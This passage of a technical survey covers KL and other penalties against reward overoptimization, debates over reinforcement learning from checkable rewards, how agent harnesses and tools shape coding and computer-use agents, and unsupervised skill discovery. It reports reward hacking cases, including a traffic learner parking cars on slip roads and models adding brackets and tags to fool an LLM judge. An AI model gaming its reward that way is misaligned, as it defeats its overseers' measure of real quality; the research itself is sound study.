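With the heavy tail, the learner can make the divergence arbitrarily small by choosing rarer and more extreme mistakes. It can raise its score by any amount with almost no penalty, but its true performance is no better than the reference policy's. With the light tail, extreme answers are so improbable under the reference policy that the divergence stays near 10.

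Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, because the features that cause a scoring model's errors, such as length or confidence, may also be related to quality.

They then examined two openly available models that score text. For ordinary text, the scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models would score unusually highly. The best sequence they found scored only 1.9 points above average, and the reference policy was so unlikely to produce it that using it 1% of the time would put the learner 13 nats away from that policy. These models therefore don't seem vulnerable to this failure, though future ones might be. A designer can rule it out by capping the score, as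 a test that gives only 0 or 1 does, but the three-answer example shows that bounded errors can still do harm.

### Actions or situations?

Small differences in action can also add up. A car that always steers slightly further left than its reference policy takes similar actions, but is soon on the wrong side of the road. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore penalises differences between how often the learner and the reference policy visit each situation (their occupancy measures).

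In a traffic simulation, average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times because the two go together when people drive normally. But a learner that controlled some of the cars and maximised average speed parked them on the slip roads. Traffic on the motorway then moved freely, while the drivers behind the parked cars waited indefinitely. The proxy failed because the learner had reached situations that normal driving almost never produces.

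Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on the true improvement over the reference policy. If c is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and improvements are in standard deviations, then

true improvement ≥ (1/c) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − c²) × χ²)]

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the two policies visit situations and choose actions in them. With c = 0.8, a proxy improvement of 1 and χ² = 1, the true improvement is at least 0.5. If χ² rises to 4, this lower bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees any improvement.

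The table gives the true reward in three of their simulations, where numbers closer to zero are better. In the glucose task, the learner gave insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. In the pandemic task, the learner set lockdown rules, and the proxy ignored their political downsides.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
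|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Penalizing changes in actions and penalizing changes in the situations reached both prevented the worst results, but in the glucose task only the penalty on situations improved on the reference policy. Giving slightly less insulin each time was a small change in actions, yet it took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The results for each penalty are from the strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer normally couldn't measure.

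The pandemic results also show that staying close to a mediocre reference policy limits how well a learner performs. The learner with the true reward did far better than any learner that had to stay close to the reference.

A chatbot that writes one answer to one question never reaches a later situation, so the distinction does not apply. In the chatbot test, changing from KL to χ² raised the true score slightly, from 16.8 to 16.9, while the reference policy scored 16.4. The distinction applies again when a language model holds a long conversation or uses tools.

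### Replacing the penalty

A KL penalty discourages good changes to the learner as well as bad ones. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a penalty on the size of the reward's gradient, which measures how quickly the average reward would change if training slightly adjusted the network's weights. They argue that scoring mistakes often form narrow peaks, such as a sudden rise in score when an answer contains certain brackets, whereas true quality changes more gradually. Penalising the gradient's size steers training away from such peaks without tying the learner to its starting point.

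Small language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters were trained to solve school mathematics problems. Either a fixed rule or another language model judged the answers. The table shows the percentage of test problems the models solved.

| Training | Rule, 0.5 billion | Rule, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
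| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the rule, the KL penalty made the smaller model worse and had little effect on the larger one. With the judge, the larger model collapsed without a penalty. Unpenalised models got undeservedly high scores from the judge by adding brackets and formatting tags. The gradient penalty gave the best result in all four columns. It also did best in a test of general instruction-following with models of up to 3 billion parameters. The largest model beat the comparison answers 59% of the time with the gradient penalty and 53% with a KL penalty.

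The mathematical argument for the method assumes continuous actions, but words are discrete, so the experiments are the main evidence. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a scoring mistake could form a broad plateau instead of a narrow peak, in which case the gradient penalty would favour the mistake.

Another approach is to fix the scoring model. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a scoring model to give low marks to answers chosen for their high scores, while still agreeing with people's recorded preferences. A program that wrote several summaries and picked the one with the highest score beat human-written summaries 32.0% of the time with the ordinary scoring model and 39.2% with the pessimistic one. A learner trained on the pessimistic scores without any KL penalty moved far from its starting policy and still wrote good summaries.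 Distance from the reference policy is therefore only a rough guide to whether a learner is exploiting its reward.

### Reasoning models

Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

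If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely.

GRPO originally included a KL penalty. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it for checkable tasks so their models could move further from the starting point, while the developers of Kimi kept it to stabilise training. A checked answer is harder to exploit than a scoring model's score, so there is less exploitation for the penalty to prevent.

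Resetting the reference is a compromise, which *ProRL* (2025) used for long training runs. Every so often, the current model becomes the new reference, so the learner no longer pays for the distance it has already covered. If it fully reaches the optimum each time, two rounds at β = 2 give

π₀ × exp(r/2) × exp(r/2) = π₀ × exp(r)

which is the result for a single round at β = 1. In the three-answer example, a reset therefore raises the worthless answer from 9% to 50%. Real training stops short of the optimum, and the route it takes also matters. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model to write summaries, resets raised its success rate against reference summaries from 62% to 78%, and no fixed β did as well. They attribute this to the long training between resets, during which the gradient shrinks.

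### Can training go beyond the base model?

Even without a penalty, the starting model still influences what a reasoning model can learn, because the learner is rewarded only for solutions it happens to produce. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards are zero, and so are the advantages. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has less than a 1% chance of solving it at least once in a group of eight attempts.

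*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) started a dispute about how much staying close to a reference policy restricts a learner. It compares models by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Reinforcement learning usually raised pass@1, but the original model matched or beat the trained one when both had many attempts. On this account, training makes existing solutions more reliable without adding new ones.

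Training can even make a model lose solutions. Suppose a base model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 2%, and training changes these figures to 100% and 0%. Pass@1 rises from 46% to 50%, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such reversals to problems like the second, which the base model can solve but not reliably. Training commits the model to one approach and removes the rarer ones that would have worked.

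*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) disagrees, arguing that training on simple steps can produce solutions that the base model lacked. Suppose a problem requires 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate at each step to 95%, it will solve the long problem 36% of the time.

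Both sides could accept that example. The base model could already have produced the solution, since its probability was not zero, but nobody would have found it in 256 attempts. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how rare a solution must be before it counts as new. The difference between a one-in-a-million chance and a one-in-three chance matters to a user who can make only a few attempts.

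Demonstrations can also supply solutions that the learner would not find. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave each model 256 attempts at its training problems to identify those it could solve barely or not at all. They chose 20 of these, trained the model on worked solutions from a teacher, and then continued with reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

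The tests covered only mathematics and five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In these tests, a small amount of outside solution knowledge achieved what the reward alone had not.

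## How do its tools shape what a language-model agent does?

Training changes what a language model tends to write, but another program has to act on that text to fix a bug or order a pair of shoes. This program, called the harness, also gives the model tools, shows it results and manages its memory. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. A designer can therefore put solution knowledge into the harness without retraining the model or changing its reward.

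### From text to action

Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, describes one of the simplest harnesses, whose main loop takes about 100 lines of code. In outline, the harness does the following:

1. Send the model the task and a record of what has happened so far.
2. Find the command in the model's reply.
3. Run the command.
4. Add the output to the record and start again, until the task is complete.

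For the second step, a harness can search the reply for a command in an agreed format or use the model's tool-calling feature, which returns the tool's name and arguments as separate fields.

Suppose the model writes text y with probability p(y), and the harness reads y as the action D(y). The agent's policy is then

π(a) = sum of p(y) over all texts y for which D(y) = a

An agent wastes a turn whenever its model writes text that doesn't correspond to any action. If a task takes 20 valid actions and the model gets the format right 60% of the time, the agent needs about 33 turns on average. It may reach its limit on turns or cost before it finishes, even if the model always chooses the right action.

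### Four ways to act

The table shows the main interfaces between a model and a computer.

| Interface | What the model writes | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | The name of a tool and its arguments, such as "edit file" with a path, the old text and the new text | A list of tools, with descriptions, checks and error messages |
| Command shell | A line of text that the operating system runs | Access to a computer and the programs already on it |
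| Code | A short program that can loop, branch and call other tools | An interpreter and any special functions |
| Mouse and keyboard | "Left click at this point" or "type this text" | Screenshots and a way to carry out clicks and key presses |

Suppose an agent has to rename a function that appears in 12 files. With typed tools, it might need one call to search, 12 to read the files and 12 to edit them. A single shell command can replace the name everywhere, but may also change longer names that contain it. A short program can loop over the files, skip the longer names and then run the tests. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang et al., 2024) argues for having agents act by writing code like this. An agent with a shell can also write and run a program, so shell and code tools overlap.

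With a mouse and keyboard, the agent could use the search-and-replace box in a text editor. It would have to find the box on a screenshot and give the position of each click in pixels, as *cua-speedrun* (2026) describes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that this interface lets an agent operate old and proprietary software that has no commands for other programs to call. But the effect of a click depends on the window layout, the timing and any pop-ups.

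A shell command returns a code showing whether it succeeded, whereas an agent that clicks through a graphical interface has to judge success from a screenshot. But according to *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), shell commands have larger consequences and are harder to undo.

### SWE-agent's special commands

Programmers rarely work in a bare shell, because code editors make the job easier. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models would also benefit from software made for them. Their main model, GPT-4 Turbo, had trouble changing a few lines of a file through a Linux shell. It could rewrite the whole file or use a search-and-replace program that is awkward for multi-line changes. Neither method showed the model the edited file.

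The researchers kept the shell but added commands for the most common jobs. A search command listed up to 50 matches and displayed a request for a narrower search if there were more. A file viewer showed 100 lines at a time. An edit command replaced a range of lines, displayed the result, and rejected the change if it introduced a syntax error. The harness also shortened all but the last five outputs in the record to one line each.

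The researchers tested the agent on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports from Python projects. The agent solves a task if its code changes pass the project's tests. The table shows the results of changing one part of the interface at a time.

| Interface | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent interface | 18.0 |
| No edit command | 10.3 |
| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0 |
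| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0 |
| No search commands | 15.7 |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3 |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7 |
| Old outputs kept in full | 15.0 |
| No worked example in the instructions | 16.3 |
| Plain shell | 11.0 |
| Plain shell, no worked example | 7.3 |

Without the edit command, the agent did no better than one with a plain shell, so the other commands helped little unless the model could also edit reliably. One percentage point is only three tasks, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

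The one-at-a-time search was modeled on search in a text editor, where people press "next" until they see what they want. GPT-4 Turbo tended to press "next" until it had looked at every match, which used up its budget or filled its memory. It did worse with this tool than with no search tool, although it could have ignored the tool and used the shell. An added action can hurt a learner that chooses it too often, as the extra macros did in the corridor.

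The syntax check helped because mistakes tended to lead to more mistakes. In a larger run of 2,294 tasks, about half of the attempts included at least one rejected edit. An agent that started editing had a 90.5% chance of eventually making a valid change, but after one rejected edit this fell to 57.2%. The check is a small restriction on the feasible set, and it hinders the agent only if the agent would otherwise pass through a broken version of the file on the way to a working one.

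The worked example showed the agent how to solve a task from start to finish. It added 3.7 points with the plain shell and 1.7 with the special commands, which suggests that a good interface can partly replace a demonstration.

Yang and colleagues arrived at this design by watching the agent fail on practice tasks and testing different settings. Much of the knowledge they built in was therefore about GPT-4 Turbo's weaknesses rather than how to repair software. The interface also worked with Claude 3 Opus, which solved 13.0% of the 300 tasks. But assumptions about a model's weaknesses can become outdated when a better model is released.

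### Back to a plain shell

In 2025 members of the same group released mini-SWE-agent, the small harness that Gulati describes. The model's only tool is a shell. Each command runs separately, and the harness adds every output to the record without shortening earlier ones. According to PyPI's *mini-swe-agent* page, it passes more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks, using newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro. Its makers recall that they used to emphasize special tools, and now write that "a lot of this is not needed at all".

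Both the models and the tasks changed between the 18% and 74% results, so the jump doesn't measure the effect of the interface. A better comparison runs the same model in each harness. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected such pairs from the benchmark's public results. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mini-SWE-agent solved 52.8% of the tasks and SWE-agent solved 9.6 points more. With the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, mini-SWE-agent solved 64.9% and the gap was 4.1 points, so the special commands still helped, but less than half as much.

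SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its value as a test. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded models had seen some of the problems during training, and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. A model that remembers a fix needs less help to find it, so part of the shrinking gap may reflect memory rather than skill.

Hu and colleagues therefore also ran their own experiments on other benchmarks, comparing mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, a commercial-style harness with many more features. On 300 repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 points with the strongest. With DeepSeek models, the advantage was small for the weakest, larger for those in the middle, and only 0.6 points for the strongest.

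The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where an agent must write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. Only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode. The extra features seem to compensate for a model's weakness when the task is familiar, but on an open-ended task only a capable enough model can use them. The argument that scale overtakes hand-built structure therefore fits the repair tasks better than ProgramBench.

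### Changing only the tools

OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent differ in many ways at once. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness whose parts they could change separately. One version had eight tools, including a shell and typed tools for reading, searching and editing files. The other had only the shell for working on the computer. Neither included web search, which could have turned up the published fixes. The table gives success rates for three sizes of Nemotron-3, in billions of parameters, and for one model from another company.

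| Model | SWE-bench Verified, all tools (%) | SWE-bench Verified, shell only (%) | Terminal-Bench, all tools (%) | Terminal-Bench, shell only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 42.4 | 28.1 | 23.6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 69.4 | 44.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6 | 45.4 | 37.1 | 43.8 |

The smallest model needed the typed tools because it had learned to use such tools in training. It called them even when the harness didn't provide them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, 66% of its shell-only attempts ended after calls to tools that didn't exist.

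With only the shell and without the typed tools, the largest Nemotron model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose by 3.6 points and its cost fell by 53%, to $1.11 per task. It combined several operations in one command, so the median size of its largest edit grew from 18 lines to 54, and it went back to change the same file less often. In effect, the model was writing its own macro-actions, whereas the typed tools divided the work into small steps that the designers had chosen.

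Mistral's model was strong overall but depended on the file tools for repair work. Without them, about a third of its attempts on SWE-bench Verified ended before it had edited anything, compared with 1% when it had all the tools. Its preference for the shell on Terminal-Bench is less certain, because the difference was only six tasks and not statistically significant. Such a preference is plausible, though, because when the model had all the tools, it used the shell for 72% of its work on Terminal-Bench and 40% on SWE-bench Verified.

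The experiment changed more than the number of tools. The file tools also blocked edits to files the agent hadn't read and triggered an automatic check after an edit. Switching to the shell removed these safeguards and changed the instructions. The results therefore compare two combinations of tools, safeguards and instructions. Fan and colleagues also ran each task only once.

Typed tools can also help strong models when added to a shell. Hu and colleagues added four tools for finding, reading, writing and editing files to mini-SWE-agent and tested it on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. The score rose by 4.6 points with Qwen3.7-Max and by 3.5 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These models may have benefited when the largest Nemotron didn't because writing a large program involves far more file handling than a typical repair.

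An agent's success also depends on what the harness keeps in the model's memory. SWE-agent gained 3 points by shortening old outputs. On ProgramBench, a more elaborate way of shortening the record lowered Qwen3.7-Max's score by 4.9 points, probably because it removed requirements the agent needed later. Fan and colleagues found that shortening helped mainly when the full record would not fit in the model's context. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised success by an average of 36 points when the model could take in 32,000 tokens, but by only 3 points at 128,000.

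### The same operations in different words

An agent may behave differently with two interfaces even if both allow the same actions. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) compared a command line with typed tools in the style of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard, and generated both interfaces from one list of operations. To go to a particular drawer, the agent wrote a command with options in one interface and a tool call with named fields in the other. The harness translated both into the same action and ran it with the same code.

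The environments were ALFWorld (a text simulation of household chores), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and ScienceWorld (simple science experiments). The table gives scores for four of the six models, with the command line first and typed tools second.

| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 / 20.1 | 59.5 / 64.4 | 39.5 / 35.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.9 / 78.4 | 61.6 / 65.7 | 61.3 / 60.7 |
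| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 56.7 / 67.2 | 84.5 / 83.3 | 51.2 / 54.0 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 99.3 / 95.5 | 83.0 / 83.5 | 77.5 / 75.3 |

Neither interface was better in general. Qwen3-14B lost more than half its score on household chores when it had to use typed tools, but did better with them in the shop. For DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the strongest model overall, the difference was always below 4 points.

Formatting mistakes explain only part of this. Of the 2,004 pairs of attempts at the same task, 94.3% diverged, usually near the start and most often because the model chose a different action. In the shop, for example, Qwen3-14B clicked more and searched less when it had typed tools. Some of the divergence could be ordinary variation between runs, so the score gaps are stronger evidence that the interface matters.

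In this experiment, the interface changed how likely the model was to choose each behaviour, while the reward and the set of possible behaviours stayed the same. Similarly, the choice between joint angles and hand positions as a robot's actions can make the same movement easier or harder to learn.

Part of the problem can be fixed without changing the interface. Shi and colleagues had the model first state its action in a neutral form, which the harness checked, and then write it in the required format. If the second step failed, the model corrected only the format and kept its decision. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, this raised the score by 0.8 to 9.0 points in all six combinations of environment and interface.

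### Screens or commands?

When Yang and colleagues built SWE-agent, they judged that language models couldn't see well enough to operate ordinary software through its windows and buttons. In WebArena, an early test of web tasks, the best GPT-4 agent completed 14% of the tasks, while people completed 78%. With newer models, operating software through the screen has become a practical alternative to using commands.

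*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications. The best agent that used only the screen completed 59.1% of the tasks. The best agent that used a prepared library of commands completed 48.2%, but this rose to 69.3% after the researchers extended the library. Much of the original gap therefore arose because the agent had no command for some of the things it needed to do. The researchers used the automatic checks on the agents' work to guide what they added, so a designer who had to choose the commands in advance would probably gain less.

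If two interfaces include the same operations, a capable model can do about equally well with either. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) tested Gemini Flash models with two such interfaces on tasks from four competitions. The scores were within 4 points of each other, and the models scored higher with the screen in two of the four.

Speed is a clearer reason to prefer commands. In *OpenComputer* (2026), an agent that used the command line averaged 141 seconds per task, while two agents that used the screen averaged 288 and 622 seconds. The agents that used the screen succeeded more often, even though the researchers had left out applications unsuitable for the command line.

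A harness can also offer both interfaces and let the model choose, so the designer doesn't have to predict which one suits each step. According to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), shell commands made up 41% of that agent's actions on one set of desktop tasks and 55% on another set with longer tasks.

### Training with the tools in place

Most of these experiments changed the harness around a finished model. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, studied what happens when the model also learns through the harness. They used reinforcement learning to train two small Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on household chores in ALFWorld. Each model trained with one of three harnesses:

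- **Sparse:** a one-line description of each tool.
- **Medium:** the same descriptions, plus a list at every step of the tools that would work at that moment.
- **Rich:** the list, fuller descriptions of when to use each tool, and a reminder of what the agent was carrying.

Both before and after training, models generally did better when the harness gave them more information. With the GRPO algorithm, the 3-billion-parameter model trained in the rich harness beat the 7-billion-parameter model trained in the sparse one by 14.1 points.

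Adding the information later was much less effective. When the 7-billion-parameter model trained in the sparse harness and received the rich one only for the test, it scored 22.5 points lower than when it trained in the rich harness from the start. A short period of extra training closed part of this gap in the smaller model. Training adapts a model to what it sees at each step, so a designer who plans to supply more information should do so before training begins.

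The researchers then changed the format of the tools. In training, the agent moved to a drawer by calling a tool named "Go". In the test, it had to call a general tool named "ReceptacleControl" and give "navigate_to" as one of the arguments. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO in the sparse harness had learned the old format so thoroughly that it succeeded 2.7% of the time in this test, compared with 13.5% for the same model before any training.

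With GiGPO, an algorithm that also gives credit to individual steps, the model trained in the sparse harness lost 47.8 points. It kept inventing plausible tools such as "GoToLocation", and 81% of its calls were invalid. The model trained in the rich harness lost 17.3 points. Apparently it had learned from the fuller descriptions to read the instructions instead of memorising tool names.

PyPI's page for mini-SWE-agent recommends a plain shell for training, to avoid fitting a model too closely to one harness. The ALFWorld results don't contradict this advice, because even the sparse harness had 13 special tools, with poor explanations of them. A shell has the advantage that the model will use the same commands elsewhere.

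The rich harness also required knowledge that a designer may not have. Its list of working tools came from the simulator, which tracks the exact state of every object. In a real kitchen, somebody would have to work out that list in advance or discover it through enough exploration.

### Letting an agent design the interface

A program can search for a good harness instead of relying on a designer's guesses. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) writes the problem as

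choose H to maximise J(M, H)

where M is a fixed model, H is the harness and J is the average score on a set of tasks. This resembles training, but the search changes the code around the model and leaves the model's weights alone.

In *Meta-Harness* (2026), a coding agent reads the code of earlier harnesses, their scores and full records of what happened when they ran, then writes a new version. Testing that version adds more records for the next attempt. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), one harness found this way raised scores on olympiad-level mathematics by an average of 4.7 points across five models that were not used in the search.

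The same approach can produce tools for a specific job. *Let Agents Design How They Search* (An, Jung and colleagues, 2026) started with an agent that used a shell to look for answers in a large collection of documents. A second, stronger model then spent ten rounds rewriting the search tools, indexes and instructions. For a collection of web pages, the second model built an index of titles and tools to find pages about a named candidate, and added an instruction to check every clue against the source.

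On 800 new questions, accuracy rose from 71.6% to 78.4%. When the second model could rewrite only the instructions, accuracy reached 75.6%, so better instructions accounted for more than half of the gain, and the new tools and indexes for much of the rest. The agent's tools also took less time to run.

People still supplied part of the design. They chose the score, the starting tools and the 30 questions used in the search, and they gave the second model the correct documents for those questions. The process can also add assumptions to the design. For a collection of biology questions, it limited searches to a single folder, which improved the results but meant the agent would miss any useful document later stored elsewhere.

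*A Decade in a Day* (2026) applies automatic design to software that already has an interface for people. Its method produces commands that a program has checked, separate commands for reading the current state, and error messages that help the agent decide what to do next. These resemble the features that Yang and colleagues had worked out by hand.

An interface found by searching with one model could be as closely tied to that model's weaknesses as SWE-agent was to GPT-4 Turbo's. An and colleagues tested this by giving the tools developed with GPT-5.4-nano, unchanged, to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini's accuracy on the web questions rose from 60.9% to 73.9%, a larger gain than GPT-5.4-nano's. The tools evidently contained useful knowledge about the documents, which were the same for both models.

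## Can learners discover useful skills without the designer?

Skill discovery begins before anyone has chosen a task, whereas an automatic search for better tools needs a task on which to score each version. The learner practises without a task reward, keeps a set of distinct behaviours, and later uses them as actions or as starting points for further training. When discovered skills are used as actions, they are options like the hand-written ones, so they can speed up exploration or slow it down for the same reasons.

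One network usually holds all the skills. It receives the state s and a skill label z and chooses action a with probability π(a|s, z), so changing z changes the behaviour. The learner still needs a reward while it practises, so designers use an intrinsic reward, calculated from the learner's own experience. Their choice of formula determines which behaviours count as different.

### Skills that an observer can identify

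Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, proposed that an observer should be able to tell from the state which skill the learner is using. Their method, DIAYN, repeats four steps:

1. Choose a skill z at random, with the same probability for each skill.
2. Follow that skill for a whole episode.
3. Train a second network, the discriminator, to guess z from each state that the learner visited.
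4. Train the policy to reach states where the discriminator guesses correctly.

The reward in the last step is

ln q(z|s) − ln p(z)

where q(z|s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill, and p(z) is the probability of choosing that skill in the first place. With ten skills, p(z) is 0.1. A state where the discriminator is 90% sure of the correct skill earns 2.2. A state that gives no clue earns 0, and a state that makes the correct skill look only 1% likely earns −2.3.

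The learner also gets a small bonus for acting randomly. A skill that moves at random stays recognisable only if it keeps away from the states other skills visit, so the bonus pushes the skills apart.

In simulation, a two-legged runner learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to walk along many different curves, but never in a straight line. Some skills happened to solve standard test tasks, but identifying which ones did required testing them with the task's reward.

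Identifiable skills can be almost the same. Suppose the corridor of 100 cells has only two skills, one that stands in cell 0 and one that stands in cell 1. A discriminator that sees the cell number always identifies the skill correctly, so each skill earns ln 2, or about 0.69, per step. They would earn the same reward if they stood at opposite ends of the corridor.

Only the bonus for randomness favours spreading the skills out. It is enough in small grid worlds, where Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the best solution divides the cells evenly among the skills. It worked less well for more complicated simulated bodies. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) found in *METRA* that DIAYN and similar methods left large parts of the space unexplored.

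### What these skills can guarantee

A set of odd-looking skills might still be valuable if it prepares the learner for whatever task comes next. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) analyzes how far this is true for skills trained to be identifiable.

They described each policy by ρ(s), the discounted share of time it spends in each state. If the reward depends only on the state, the return is proportional to

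sum over all s of ρ(s) r(s)

The achievable values of ρ form a shape with flat sides and corners. Every reward has a best policy at one of the corners, and every corner is best for some reward. Making skills as identifiable as possible puts them at corners, as far as possible from their average, so each skill is the best policy for some reward. This is a weak guarantee because that reward may not be for anything useful. For example, a robot's skill of lying on its back is the best policy for a reward for lying on its back.

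The skills also can't cover every task. Unless several corners are equally far from the average, the method finds at most as many distinct skills as there are states. The number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With 10 states and 4 actions, the method finds at most 10 skills, while there can be up to 1,048,576 corners. A learner that just picks its best skill for a new task will often fall short of the best policy.

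The positive result concerns the average of the skills, taken as a distribution over states. Suppose the learner starts from some distribution and adapts it to a new reward. Its total cost is

return still missing after adapting + KL(adapted distribution ‖ starting distribution)

An opponent then chooses the reward that makes this cost as large as possible. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the average of the skills is the starting point with the lowest worst-case cost. However, their learner can move directly from one distribution over states to another. A real learner must find actions that produce the new distribution, which is often the hard part.

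Early results were also mixed. In *URLB*, Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) let learners practise for 2 million steps without a task reward, then gave them 100,000 steps on one of twelve simulated walking and reaching tasks. The best methods reached 40–70% of the score of a learner trained for 2 million steps on the task itself. Methods that learned explicit skills generally did worse than methods that rewarded surprise or variety. In 9 of 18 comparisons, longer practice didn't improve the results or made them worse.

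*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports a later method that scored close to the maximum on this benchmark using camera images. But the benchmark's practice and test environments are almost identical, which helps a learner that builds a model of how its environment works. The high score is therefore weak evidence that the method prepares a learner for unfamiliar surroundings.

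### Skills that go far

METRA, the method of Park and colleagues, rewards distance instead of identifiability. A network φ turns each state into a short list of numbers, and z is a direction in the resulting space. The reward for moving from s to s′ is

[φ(s′) − φ(s)] · z

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Training adjusts φ and the policy together to make this reward large, subject to the condition that

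|φ(s′) − φ(s)| ≤ 1

for any two states that are one step apart. Without the condition, φ could make any small movement look enormous. With it, the distance between two states in the learned space can't exceed the number of steps needed to get from one to the other.

In the corridor, φ can be the cell number, with z equal to +1 or −1. A robot that starts in cell 50 with z = +1 collects a total reward of 49 by walking to cell 99, but only 1 by stopping in cell 51. The intermediate terms cancel over an episode, as they do with potential-based rewards, but here the total is meant to depend on where the learner finishes, because it measures how far the learner has travelled in direction z.

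Time is a useful measure of distance when the learner sees only camera images. Switching off a light changes every pixel in one step, whereas crossing a large room may change only a few pixels but takes many steps. Because φ has few dimensions, it tends to capture the changes that take longest. With two numbers to describe a simulated ant, it tends to track the ant's position on the floor, because crossing the floor takes much longer than moving a leg.

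In simulation, METRA was the only method tested that discovered varied ways of moving around for a four-legged robot and a humanoid, both learning from images. It could also move toward a goal state g without further training, by choosing the skill z that points from φ(s) to φ(g).

One weakness is that distance in the learned space is the same in both directions, even when travel time differs. If a robot can jump off a ledge in one step but needs 100 steps to climb back, the learned distance between the top and bottom can be at most 1. The reward then greatly underestimates how hard the top is to reach.

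### Following the slowest features

Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, derived options from the shape of the environment. They treat states as points on a map and draw a link between any two that are one step apart. The matrix A records the links, and the diagonal matrix D records how many links each state has. The graph Laplacian is

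L = D − A

Its eigenvectors are lists e, with one number per state, that satisfy Le = λe. The eigenvalue λ measures how sharply the numbers change between linked states, so a small λ means the feature changes slowly as the learner moves around. The table gives all three eigenvectors for a three-cell corridor.

| λ | Left, middle, right | Option that raises the feature | Option that lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
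| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | None | None |
| 1 | 1, 0, −1 | Go to the left end | Go to the right end |
| 3 | 1, −2, 1 | Go to either end | Go to the middle |

The intrinsic reward for an option is e(s′) − e(s), or its negative, and the option ends when the learner can gain no more of this reward. Slower features give longer journeys.

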